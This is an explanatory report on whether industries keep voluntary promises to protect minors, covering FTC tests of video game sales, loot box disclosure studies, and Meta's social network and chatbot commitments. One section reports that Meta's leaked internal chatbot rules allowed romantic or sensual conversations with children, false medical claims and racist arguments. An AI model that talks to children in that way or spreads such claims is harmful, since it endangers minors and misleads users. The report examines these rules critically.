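Part of the fall between 2006 and 2008 comes from a change in the sample. In the 2005–06 survey, the FTC visited 306 branches of national retailers, which sold the game 35 per cent of the time, and 100 local and regional shops, which sold it 63 per cent of the time. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports that the 2008 survey covered 253 shops, and the results by retailer show that all of them belonged to large chains. The rate at large chains still fell a lot, from 35 per cent to 20 and then 13. The later surveys don't show whether small shops improved too.

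### Why games did better than films and music

The FTC ran the same test on other products. The results below come from the surveys that the FTC published in 2011 and the FTC published after its 2012 tests:

| Product | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| CDs with a parental advisory label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

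The CD figure measures how easily teenagers could buy music labelled as explicit, and is not a true compliance rate. The warning label gives no age. The artist and record company decide whether to use it, and nobody independent reviews their decision. In 2000 the FTC asked six music retailers with physical shops about their policies. Three sold labelled recordings to children of any age, and another refused only those under 13. A shop that sold a labelled CD to a 14-year-old was therefore not necessarily breaking any rule, even its own.

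R-rated DVDs are a better comparison because they had the same age limit and many of the same shops sold them. In 2008, Best Buy turned away 80 per cent of the teenagers who tried to buy a game but only 38 per cent of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD (FTC 2008). In 2012, Target refused all 37 attempts to buy a game but sold an R-rated DVD in 51 per cent of attempts. A sample of 37 is small, and a chain that normally sold games to one teenager in 20 could easily have refused all 37 by chance. But the gap between games and DVDs is too large to be chance. Target was evidently able to refuse sales, so the difference must lie in how it treated games.

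One explanation is that the game industry checked the shops itself. In 2006 the ESRB and leading retailers formed a council whose members promised to enforce the ratings. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *The ESRB*, the council hired the same mystery-shopping firm as the FTC and shared the results with the chains. The chains also added prompts at the till. A manager could then find out which shops were failing before the government did. Patricia Vance, the ESRB's president since 2002, called the early FTC results "a pretty strong wake-up call" in Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride* (2022).

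The fall from 69 to 42 per cent happened before the council existed, so the council can't have caused it. Legislators were also threatening game shops then. California passed a law in 2005 with fines of up to $1,000 for selling a violent game to a minor. According to Game Developer, a federal bill proposed fines of $5,000 for repeat offences and an FTC investigation of the ESRB. These measures targeted games in particular, which may be why the same shops were laxer about DVDs. The surveys can't separate the effects of these threats and the industry's own efforts, but the two probably reinforced each other.

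### What a refusal at the till is worth

The surveys tested only whether a teenager alone in a shop could buy a game. When the FTC surveyed parents in 2000, only 15 per cent said that their child bought games without an adult. In 38 per cent of families an adult bought the games, and in 45 per cent the adult and child bought them together. The shop surveys could not show whether parents who bought an M-rated game for a 14-year-old had considered the rating and decided the game was fine, or had never looked at the rating. They also did not test online purchases, and in 2000 none of the retailers the FTC contacted asked online customers their age.

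The FTC also accepted the ESRB's ratings, so its surveys are not evidence that the ratings were accurate. It did not follow up with the children whom shops turned away, so whether they benefited is unknown. Still, the test was cheap, simple and hard for a company to dispute, and researchers now test chatbots in a similar way, using accounts registered to fictional teenagers.

### Hot Coffee

In September 2004 Take-Two Interactive and its subsidiary Rockstar Games submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* for rating, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The game was about gang crime, and the ESRB rated it M. But the discs contained nude female characters and an unfinished sex game that Rockstar had disabled but not removed. In 2005 players released a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked this material on computers. Console owners later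 found ways to access it too.

Maragos (2005) reported that on 20 July 2005 the ESRB changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto* to AO and told shops to stop selling the game until the publisher had corrected it. Many national retailers removed it from their shelves. Take-Two agreed to relabel or recall its stock and release a patch that disabled the program. It later sold a new M-rated version without the sexual material. The FTC reported that returned copies cost the company $24.5 million.

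M games are rated for ages 17 and up and AO games for 18 and up, so the new rating would have done little to a publisher if shops had ignored it. It was very expensive because shops refused to sell AO games. Even the ESRB's maximum fine, which it raised to $1 million in 2006, is about a twenty-fifth of what the returns cost Take-Two. The board was also willing to act against a major publisher and one of its best-selling games, which is some evidence that the industry had not captured it, although it acted under pressure from politicians, including Senator Hillary Clinton.

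The case is less encouraging about detection. Hobbyists found the hidden material months after release, and the ESRB's raters could not have seen it because the video they reviewed left it out. The board's current rules require publishers to disclose such content, but a violation may still go unnoticed unless somebody searches the game's files.

The FTC then accused the companies of deceiving customers. No law required them to have the game rated, but they had advertised it as rated M without saying what else was on the disc. Under the settlement, they had to disclose content relevant to a rating and set up a system to review everything in their games before submitting them to be rated. They paid no fine, according to GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe*, but future violations could cost up to $11,000 each. A company can therefore face legal action for misleading the public about its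 part in a scheme, even if the scheme is voluntary.

### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

California's 2005 law banned selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18 and required a label on them. Trade associations for shops and game makers sued before it took effect, and a judge blocked it. Courts had also struck down similar laws in other states. In June 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against California by seven votes to two.

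Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the state had not proved that violent games harm children. After considering the ESRB's ratings and the FTC's surveys, he also wrote that the rating system "does much to ensure that minors cannot purchase seriously violent games", a passage the ESRB quotes on its website. He did not consider closing the modest gap that remained a compelling reason to restrict speech.

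The shops' record of enforcing the ratings had become part of the industry's defence against regulation. It was probably not decisive, since California would still have had to prove harm even if every shop had ignored the ratings. But poor enforcement would have made the law look more necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, pointed out that a fifth of teenagers could still buy the games and warned that the industry could return to its old habits, since the ruling gave it less reason to police itself. The economic model of self-regulation would predict the same once a threat disappears. But the FTC's next survey, about a year after the decision, found no sign of this, with the purchase rate still at 13 per cent. By then the chains had policies, trained staff and tills that prompted for a customer's age, and keeping these cost them little. However, the FTC was still checking, and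 only a year had passed. The ESRB's website still gives that survey's 87 per cent refusal rate in the present tense, although its own chronology lists no FTC survey after 2012.

Many players no longer buy games in shops. For games sold only as downloads, the developer fills in a questionnaire and software immediately assigns a rating. This resembles the scheme the senators criticised in 1994, except that the ESRB can test a game after release and correct its rating. Google, Nintendo and Sony use these ratings in their online stores, but Steam, the largest store for computer games, does not require them. The industry's advertising rules are also softer for downloads, since the ESRB only "strongly" encourages publishers to follow them.

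An online store has no clerk to ask a customer's age, so much depends on parents and the controls they set. In a 2025 survey cited by the ESRB, 83 per cent of parents whose children play games knew the ratings, and 77 per cent said they regularly checked them before buying. In the FTC's 2000 survey, 61 per cent knew that games had ratings. Both surveys rely on what parents reported, and the FTC's undercover shoppers did not carry out a comparable test of what a 14-year-old can download.

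## Loot boxes: the games industry's promises tested

A loot box is a purchase inside a video game that gives the player a random reward, such as a weapon, an outfit or a star footballer for a virtual team. The games industry has promised to publish the odds, to label games that sell loot boxes and, in the UK, to stop children buying them without a parent's knowledge. American shops learned to enforce the industry's age ratings, but when researchers tested its promises about loot boxes, they found that companies often broke them.

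### Paying for a chance

Players often buy loot boxes with a game's own currency, which they first buy with real money. A child might pay for a bundle of gems and then spend the gems on boxes, so a parent who checks the bill sees only the purchase of gems. The best rewards can be rare. Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023), in *What are the odds?*, give the example of *Art of Conquest*, in which a box cost £2.50 and the chance of some rewards was 1 in 125,000. If the odds stayed the same for every box, a player would spend £312,500 on average to get one.

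The concern is that loot boxes resemble gambling and are open to children. In its *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes*, the UK government reported an association between loot boxes and harm but could not establish that one caused the other. People who already have a gambling problem may simply be drawn to loot boxes. A small number of high-spending players generate most loot box revenue, according to Close and Lloyd's *Lifting the lid on loot boxes* (2021). The government also concluded that loot boxes do not meet the legal definition of gambling, so the Gambling Act does not keep children away from them.

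### Odds in the UK and China

Apple requires games in its App Store to disclose the odds of each type of reward before a player pays. To see how many did, Xiao and colleagues examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in the UK on 21 June 2021. They played each game for 40 minutes to look for loot boxes, and searched online videos and screenshots if they found none. They then looked for the odds in the game and on its official website, and counted a disclosure in either place, however obscure. In *8 Ball Pool*, for example, players could reach the odds only through a button in the settings menu, with no mention of it on the purchase screen.

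Of 75 games with loot boxes, 64.0 per cent disclosed the odds. The law requires disclosure in mainland China, where an earlier study of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games found that 95.6 per cent of the 91 games with loot boxes disclosed the odds.

Apple's rule also applied in China, so the comparison is between a platform's rule alone and the same rule backed by law. The law is the most natural explanation for the gap, but it may not explain all of it. The two studies took place in different years, and only eight games appeared on both lists. Publishers that earn most of their money in China may also differ from those that do well in the UK in ways unrelated to the law.

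The law also didn't make the odds easy to find. Only 5.5 per cent of the Chinese games showed them automatically on the purchase page, compared with one game in the UK. Later research in China found games that published odds for their main loot box but not for smaller ones, so the 95.6 per cent figure probably overstates how fully companies complied.

An unenforced law can be less effective than a platform's rule. Belgium tried to ban loot boxes in 2018 by treating them as unlicensed gambling, but in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold them. Xiao and Lund (2025) argue in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* that a regulator with the budget and staff to monitor traditional gambling companies could not also police a games industry made up of many smaller firms, often based abroad.

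### Labels for new games only

In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), announced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" for games with loot boxes. The label did not affect the age rating, so a game rated suitable for three-year-olds could carry it.

The ESRB and PEGI define loot boxes in almost the same way, so they should label the same games. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) found that 60.6 per cent of the games labelled by either board had no label from the other. Most of these mismatches arose because the ESRB refused to label older games, while PEGI went back and labelled many of them. On a count that Xiao considers more equitable, the mismatch was 16.1 per cent. Xiao identified only five cases in which a board was clearly at fault for missing a loot box, and the boards admitted fault in two. Parents could generally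 rely on the label for a new console game.

On mobile, by contrast, Xiao found no label on 71 per cent of the popular Google Play games that earlier studies had identified as selling loot boxes. Google Play gets its ratings from the International Age Rating Coalition, an alliance of rating boards that runs the automated questionnaire for digital games. The coalition required the label only for games submitted after February 2022, so many of the unlabelled games that Xiao counts as non-compliant were probably following its policy.

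That exemption covers a large part of the market, because successful mobile games stay popular for years. Xiao and Lund found that 41 of the 50 highest-earning iPhone games in the UK in January 2024 had loot boxes. Six months later, 40 of those 41 were still in the top 100.

### The UK tries industry rules first

In July 2022 the UK government decided not to legislate on loot boxes. PC Gamer reported in *UK Government's loot box inquiry says no changes to law* that Nadine Dorries, the minister responsible, said legislating would be "premature" before trying stronger industry measures. The government said it would "not hesitate to consider legislative options" if companies failed to improve protections. The charity Parent Zone argued in *What's wrong with the Government's announcement on loot boxes* that the industry had little incentive to restrain a business worth £700 million in the UK.

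The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) brought together companies including Apple, Google, Sony, Nintendo and Electronic Arts to write the rules. In *Loot boxes in video games*, published in July 2023, DCMS argued that industry rules could adapt more quickly than a law and carried less risk of unintended consequences. It asked the industry to report back on how far companies had adopted the rules.

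The trade body Ukie published the resulting 11 principles on 18 July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. Some, such as a promise of more lenient refunds, are hard to test from outside, but three are not:

- Principle 1: companies should provide controls that "effectively restrict" under-18s from getting a paid loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge.
- Principle 4: they should disclose that a game has loot boxes before anyone buys or downloads it.
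- Principle 5: they should give clear odds.

Ukie said companies that ignore the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*.

### What Xiao and Lund found

Xiao and Lund registered their methods in advance and decided that a compliance rate below 80 per cent would be inadequate. They also invited DCMS and Ukie to state beforehand how they would interpret different results, but both declined.

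Researchers sampled the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in the UK on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July, the day the one-year grace period ended. A researcher played each game for an hour, gave an age of 17 whenever a game asked, and tried to buy a loot box or the currency for one. In the second round, the researcher went back and spent real money, in case a game asked for consent only when the player exchanged the currency for a box.

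| Share of games with loot boxes that | January sample | July sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sought explicit parental consent before a purchase | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosed loot boxes on their App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Gave odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Gave odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |

The consent figure leaves out games that refused to let a 17-year-old play at all. If those count as compliant, the July rate rises to 12.5 per cent, but most of their age checks were easy to get around. *Coin Master* asked players to confirm that they were over 18 and offered no other button. *Toy Blast*, which Apple rated suitable for four-year-olds, turned away anyone who gave an age under 18 but then let them enter a different age.

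Every game that disclosed its loot boxes did so in text that appeared only after the user tapped "more" on the App Store page. Some of the disclosed odds were also too imprecise to be much use. Electronic Arts put the chance of certain rewards in one game at "<1%", which satisfied the principles. After South Korea began enforcing a disclosure law, the company had to give a more exact figure, 0.045 per cent.

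The 8.6 per cent figure comes from a stricter test than the 64.0 per cent of 2021, because the earlier study did not require odds for every loot box. The last row of the table is a closer comparison, and it suggests that the principles changed very little. Ukie's definition of a loot box also covers minor features that few people would call loot boxes. In *Minecraft*, it covered a world that players could buy, where defeated enemies dropped random items. Some games therefore failed the stricter test even though they had published odds for the loot boxes that mattered most.

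On 25 June 2024 Xiao sent Ukie and DCMS a list of the games that had failed to disclose their loot boxes or odds, with screenshots. Even without the principles, these failures broke Apple's rules or advertising rules. Ukie did not reply, but DCMS told Xiao it understood that Ukie had contacted the app stores. When Xiao and Lund checked again, 11 of 72 games had added a notice about loot boxes, at least some because Xiao had complained to regulators in other countries. None of the 70 games with missing odds had supplied them all. No game on the list had become fully compliant, and Apple had not removed any.

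Some of the games that failed came from companies that had helped write the principles. Activision Blizzard King did not disclose the loot boxes in *Call of Duty: Mobile*, and Electronic Arts and Take-Two each left out some odds.

### Ukie's objections

Ukie rejected the findings. It told Mobilegamer.biz that the study had a narrow sample, covered a single platform that does not use the industry's standard ratings, left out parental controls on the device, and had not been peer reviewed.

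The last complaint is out of date, since the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2025. The sample was indeed narrow, and the results are weak evidence about consoles, where the rating boards have more control. But these were the games British iPhone users spent the most on, and Xiao and Lund expect less popular games to do worse. Apple had also sat on the group that drew up the principles.

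Ukie's point about parental controls is stronger. Apple's Ask to Buy feature holds a child's purchase until a parent approves it. Xiao and Lund excluded it because parents must switch it on and because the approval request shows only the gems. They also found a notice on the App Store page for one game, *Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle*, asking players not to use the feature because it could cause errors.

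These are good reasons to think Ask to Buy is inadequate, but Principle 1 does not require the control to be inside the game. It says companies should introduce controls to parents during set-up and "unboxing", which sounds more like setting up a new phone or console than installing an app. A family with Ask to Buy switched on arguably has what the industry promised. The finding that no game sought consent is sound, but whether every game broke Principle 1 depends on how one reads the principle.

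The objection does not explain the other two results. When Ukie first raised it, in December 2023, Xiao offered to leave Principle 1 aside and asked what compliance rates Ukie would accept for disclosing loot boxes and their odds, but Ukie did not answer.

### Why app stores did not act like the shops

The shops and the app stores both made money from the products they were supposed to restrict, so a share of the revenue can't be the whole explanation. But they had very different amounts at stake. A shop that refused to sell an M-rated game to a 14-year-old lost one sale and could still sell the game to adults. Apple's main sanction was to remove a game and give up its commission on everything players spent in it. Of the 83 games with loot boxes in the January sample, 81 had broken at least one of the disclosure rules, so consistent enforcement would have removed most of the top 100, and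 companies had little reason to believe that Apple would do that.

Ukie could not enforce the principles either. It told Mobilegamer.biz that it was "not a regulator" and had no formal enforcement powers, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier talk of severe fines. It had no equivalent of the ESRB's fines or the console makers' licences, and the principles did not create one. Xiao and other academics had advised Ukie and DCMS to set up a way of enforcing the principles. Nobody could enforce Principle 1, because neither the app stores nor the rating boards had a matching rule.

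Many of the publishers were also based abroad. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority can act against an App Store page that fails to mention loot boxes, but only if the company is based in the UK. It ruled against Hutch Games, the maker of *F1 Clash*, which then added a notice. The makers of *Township* and *Rush Royale* made similar changes after complaints to the Irish and Dutch advertising regulators, before either regulator had published a ruling.

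Those cases suggest that cost was not the main obstacle to disclosure. Adding a sentence to an App Store page takes a few minutes, and companies did it once somebody complained about them by name. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 previously studied games disclosed their loot boxes, compared with none of the 13 that researchers were examining for the first time. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern fits the economic model's emphasis on detection. The FTC regularly tested American game shops, but in the UK a researcher did much of the checking and filed complaints one at a time.

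The state had stronger powers but did not use them. Xiao and Lund argue that hiding loot boxes or their odds misleads consumers and is therefore already illegal, but they know of no consumer protection authority that has brought a case against a game company over it.

### New ratings and a second chance

PEGI went further than the UK principles in 2026. Since June, it has rated any newly submitted game with paid random items at least 16. The football series *EA Sports FC* had been rated 3, and VGC's *All games with loot boxes in them* reported that the next edition would be rated 16 unless Electronic Arts removed the loot boxes. In October, the UK's rating authority also began to re-rate older digital games, according to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026). This closes much of the gap that had weakened the warning labels.

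PEGI was following Germany, whose rating board had made similar changes after the country amended its youth protection law. The law firm Bird & Bird also saw the new ratings as an attempt to get ahead of European legislation. PEGI's own account was similar. Notes of a June briefing, Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), record the view that self-regulation needs some government pressure as well as industry support.

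The same notes describe two weaknesses. Apple and Steam remain outside PEGI's system, and developers are moving to Steam because it has fewer rules. In Germany, a game can earn a lower rating if spending is off by default, but only one game had done this in two years. Most publishers apparently prefer a higher age rating to requiring a parent to switch spending on. A rating of 16 also does not protect 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the UK principles were meant to cover, and it does not by itself stop a younger child who already has the game from making a purchase.

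On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban the sale of loot boxes to under-18s. Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026) explains that the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on a text, and that it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. A leaked draft would also have let players of any age switch loot boxes off, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026).

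The UK government published its own evaluation of the principles on 4 December. The consultancy PUBLIC ran it with the University of York, and Xiao advised them, so it is not entirely independent of the earlier work. Indie Tooling reports that the researchers surveyed 2,493 children aged 11 to 17 through a convenience sample of schools between September 2024 and April 2025. In the previous year, 45 per cent had spent money on loot boxes, other random rewards or in-game currency. That is an upper limit for loot boxes alone, since children can spend the currency on other things. In a separate survey of 2,331 parents, about a third had never heard of loot boxes.

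The researchers also played 20 popular games for two hours each. Eight of the mobile games sold loot boxes, and two of them gave odds for every box the researchers found. Ukie had relied heavily on this study in its reply to Xiao, before the results came out. Eight games are too few for a reliable rate, but the result gives Ukie little evidence against the 8.6 per cent figure.

*Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (DCMS, 2026) concluded that the existing measures had "not been fully effective". It set out a four-point plan for better age assurance, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and obligations to monitor and report progress. Ukie agreed to lead the work. Its chief executive, Nick Poole, said parental controls, spending limits and the new ratings were already helping parents.

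Tupikova reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* (2026) that the detailed plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government says it will consider legislation if progress lags. The government gave the industry much the same warning in July 2022. Companies that ignored the principles kept selling loot boxes for more than two years after the deadline, the kind of delay Glachant's model predicts.

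## Meta: promises about minors on social networks and in chatbots

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made promises about users under 18 since 2009, and outside researchers have repeatedly tested those promises. In 2025, a leaked document showed what Meta's staff had agreed its chatbots could say to children.

### The Safer Social Networking Principles

In February 2009 Facebook and 16 other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Myspace, signed the Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU (European Commission, 2009). The Commission had brokered the agreement, but no law required anyone to sign or comply. The seven principles covered safety information, age limits, privacy tools, reports of abuse, illegal content, personal information and each company's review of its own methods. The easiest measure to test was making minors' profiles private by default, visible only to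 contacts the user had approved.

Companies had until April 2009 to tell the Commission how they would apply the principles, according to Comms Business. Researchers working for the Commission then compared each company's declaration with the principles, and its website with the declaration. They registered as children and as adults, searched for profiles and reported abuse. Lobe and Staksrud (2010), in *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles*, and Donoso (2011), in *Results of the Assessment of the Implementation*, give these results for Facebook:

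| | First test, 2009 | Second test, December 2010 to January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see a minor's personal information by default | Friends | Friends, friends of friends and networks (contact details: friends only) |
| Registering below the minimum age of 13 | Facebook refused an 11-year-old, but let the tester register as a 15-year-old after deleting a cookie | Facebook refused a 9-year-old, but let the testers try again successfully after restarting the browser |
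| Finding a minor on Facebook | A search found a 13-year-old but not a 15-year-old | Adults generally needed the minor's email address or profile link |
| Reporting abuse | Automatic reply that no further notification would follow | Acknowledgement only, and the offensive posts stayed up |

Facebook's default privacy setting became looser between the two tests. Under the new default, a 14-year-old with 150 friends, each of whom had 150 friends, could be showing her profile to thousands of strangers. The different testers and language versions used in the two rounds are unlikely to explain the change, because Facebook's updated declaration described the wider setting. Donoso still rated Facebook "rather satisfactory" on the principle that covered default privacy. One of the two marks compared the website only with the company's declaration, so a company could improve that mark by promising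 less.

To test how sites handled abuse, the researchers invented a bully who posted an offensive photograph and nasty comments on another child's profile. The victim reported them to Facebook and received an acknowledgement but no further reply. Arto, a Danish site with about 90,000 profiles, received a similar report on Christmas Day and replied within an hour and a half. It deleted one bully's account but ignored a second bully and let the first register again with the same email address.

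Other companies did no better on privacy. In the first round, 40 per cent of them limited minors' profiles to friends by default, according to Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament. Out-Law News reported that only 9 of 22 sites answered complaints in that round. In the second round, only 2 of 14 sites, Bebo and Myspace, had adequate default settings. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner responsible, said she was "disappointed" (the European Commission's *Only two social networking sites protect privacy of minors' profiles by default*).

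Greens/EFA had called for legislation if companies failed to act voluntarily. But when the 2011 results came out, a Commission spokesman said "we're in the domain of self-regulation" and asked for a better version of the principles, according to the International Business Times. The Commission had paid for independent tests and published the results by company, which is more than most schemes do. In terms of the economic model, detection was likely, but a company that broke its promise had little reason to expect a law.

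### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram in 2024. The accounts are private by default, a setting Facebook had agreed in 2009 to give minors' profiles. They are also supposed to stop adults from messaging teenagers who do not follow them.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who had worked on child safety, tested Instagram's safety tools with teenage test accounts in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, checked the results that June and July. The children's advocacy group Fairplay and other campaigners published the results in September in *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

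Eight of 47 Instagram safety features (17 per cent) worked as Meta had described. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of the tools were ineffective, which leaves about nine that worked in part. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them.

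tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says* reported that Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading. The researchers had compiled their list from more than a decade of Instagram's announcements, and some of the features no longer existed. That is a reasonable way to check whether Meta kept its word, but it doesn't mean that 64 per cent of the tools teenagers have today are broken. The count also weights every feature equally, although a failure to block messages from strangers is worse than a faulty reminder to take a break. The academics' check is important because the campaigners wanted stricter laws and so had a reason to look for failures.

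Meta's competitors seem to have similar problems. The Social Science Research Council published a later test of four platforms, in which 51 of 86 advertised child safety features were broken, missing or too hard for a child to find. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction.

### A film rating for a changing feed

On 14 October 2025, about three weeks after Béjar's results came out, Meta announced that it would use the PG-13 film rating to guide what teenagers could see on Teen Accounts. The head of the Motion Picture Association objected the same day, and two weeks later the association sent a cease-and-desist letter. In it, the association called Meta's marketing "literally false and highly misleading", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Motion Picture Association issues cease-and-desist to Meta over ‘PG-13’ teen filters*. PG-13 is a registered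 certification mark, a trademark showing that a product has met the mark owner's standard, but the association had not rated anything on Instagram.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) also argued that Meta's comparison to PG-13 could erode parents' trust in film ratings (Ortutay 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). Outside raters judge a finished film, while an Instagram feed is different for each teenager and changes whenever someone posts. Meta also writes the standard and applies it to its own product. The MPA complained in its letter that Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated tools (Briefly, *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*).

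Mistakes by Instagram's filter are also harder for outsiders to notice than mistakes in film ratings. Anyone can watch a film that was rated too leniently and complain, but the teenager who sees an unsuitable post may be the only person in a position to notice that the filter let it through. Suppose one in a hundred of the posts that pass the filter is unsuitable. A teenager who scrolls past 300 posts a day would see three of them, and no parent could tell this from the label.

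Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram’s Use Of ‘PG-13’* called the dispute "silly from the start" because Meta was using a label parents knew to explain its settings. Parents trust that label partly because outsiders assign it, even if few can have thought a committee reviewed every Instagram post. Meta was relying on that trust without having outsiders rate its content.

In December Meta changed its description of Instagram teen accounts to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+", according to a timeline from the Motion Picture Association (2026). Meta and the association settled on 31 March 2026, and Meta agreed to "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 from 15 April (Engadget's *Meta will "substantially reduce" describing Instagram teen accounts as PG-13*). The agreement covered the label and did not require Meta to let outsiders check the filter. The association got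 Meta to change its wording within about two months because it owned a trademark, which gave it a right that parents who thought the description misleading did not have.

### What Meta's chatbots could say

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and character chatbots, some of which people use as companions. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed the internal rules for both, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot when building and training it.

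The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, and said they had been a mistake. The number of departments that approved the rules makes that explanation harder to believe, although people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example. The document doesn't show how often chatbots flirted or engaged in romantic role-play with children.

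Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to Meta that the company had revised the rules only after outsiders learned of them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and later that month 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. The story also added to the pressure for state and federal laws on chatbots.

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's systems classified as teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta AI.

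Since then Meta has added promises about its AI assistant. In July it said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with it suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026)). In October it brought parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

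This gives teenagers some privacy, which may make them more willing to ask embarrassing questions. But a parent who learns that a child has been discussing relationships can't tell whether the chatbot gave advice or flirted. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the suicide alerts. A tester could pose as a distressed teenager whose account is linked to a parent's and see whether an alert arrives, but only Meta has the data to estimate how many real cases trigger no alert.

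### Published promises and internal rules

If a company's published promise to parents about a product conflicts with its internal rules for building that product, the product will probably follow the internal rules. Staff and contractors who train a chatbot work from those rules and may never look at the company's page for parents.

Outsiders can use test accounts to show that a chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old, but they can't tell from the chats whether the company's rules allowed it. If the chatbot broke the rules, engineers need to fix it, but if the rules allowed the flirting, managers need to change them.

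The FTC found a similar gap between video game companies' advertising code and their marketing plans, but only because it obtained the plans, whereas Reuters had to rely on a leak. A company that expects neither a leak nor an official request for its documents has little reason to fear that anyone will discover a bad internal rule.

Willison understood why Meta had kept the document confidential, but wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. There are real arguments for secrecy, because rules about borderline replies need explicit examples, which look terrible in a headline and could help users get around the restrictions. But these arguments justify withholding only some of the examples. Meta could still have told parents whether it allowed its chatbots to flirt with children.

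American consumer law makes published promises partly enforceable, as the makers of *Grand Theft Auto* found after Hot Coffee. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered the company to protect its youngest users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*).

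A separate New Mexico case, about privacy rather than minors, led to a much larger penalty. In September a jury found that Facebook had misled users about how it protected their data, violating consumer law over 43 million times. Schuettler's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had also lied about removing harmful content. Meta must pay $25 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

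These penalties make it riskier to break a public promise, but they may also encourage companies to promise less. It is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise, such as alerting parents to a suicide risk, than a vague one to take safety seriously. A company that publishes nothing about how its chatbots treat children leaves a court with fewer statements to test.

### The 2026 settlement

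In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over harm to children. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could cost Meta about $18 billion (AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026)).

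Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the protections for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram. By default, teenagers get two hours a day across both apps and can't use most features between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the daily limit. Meta must also keep teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default and maintain its "13+" content settings. The agreement turns several protections that began as voluntary commitments into legal duties, and most of its terms last ten years.

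An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta and a committee of attorneys general will choose the auditor together. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can ignore other recommendations.

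That is far more access than Béjar or the Commission's researchers had. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential. So parents will probably not see figures for Instagram comparable to the game shop results that the FTC published by retailer.

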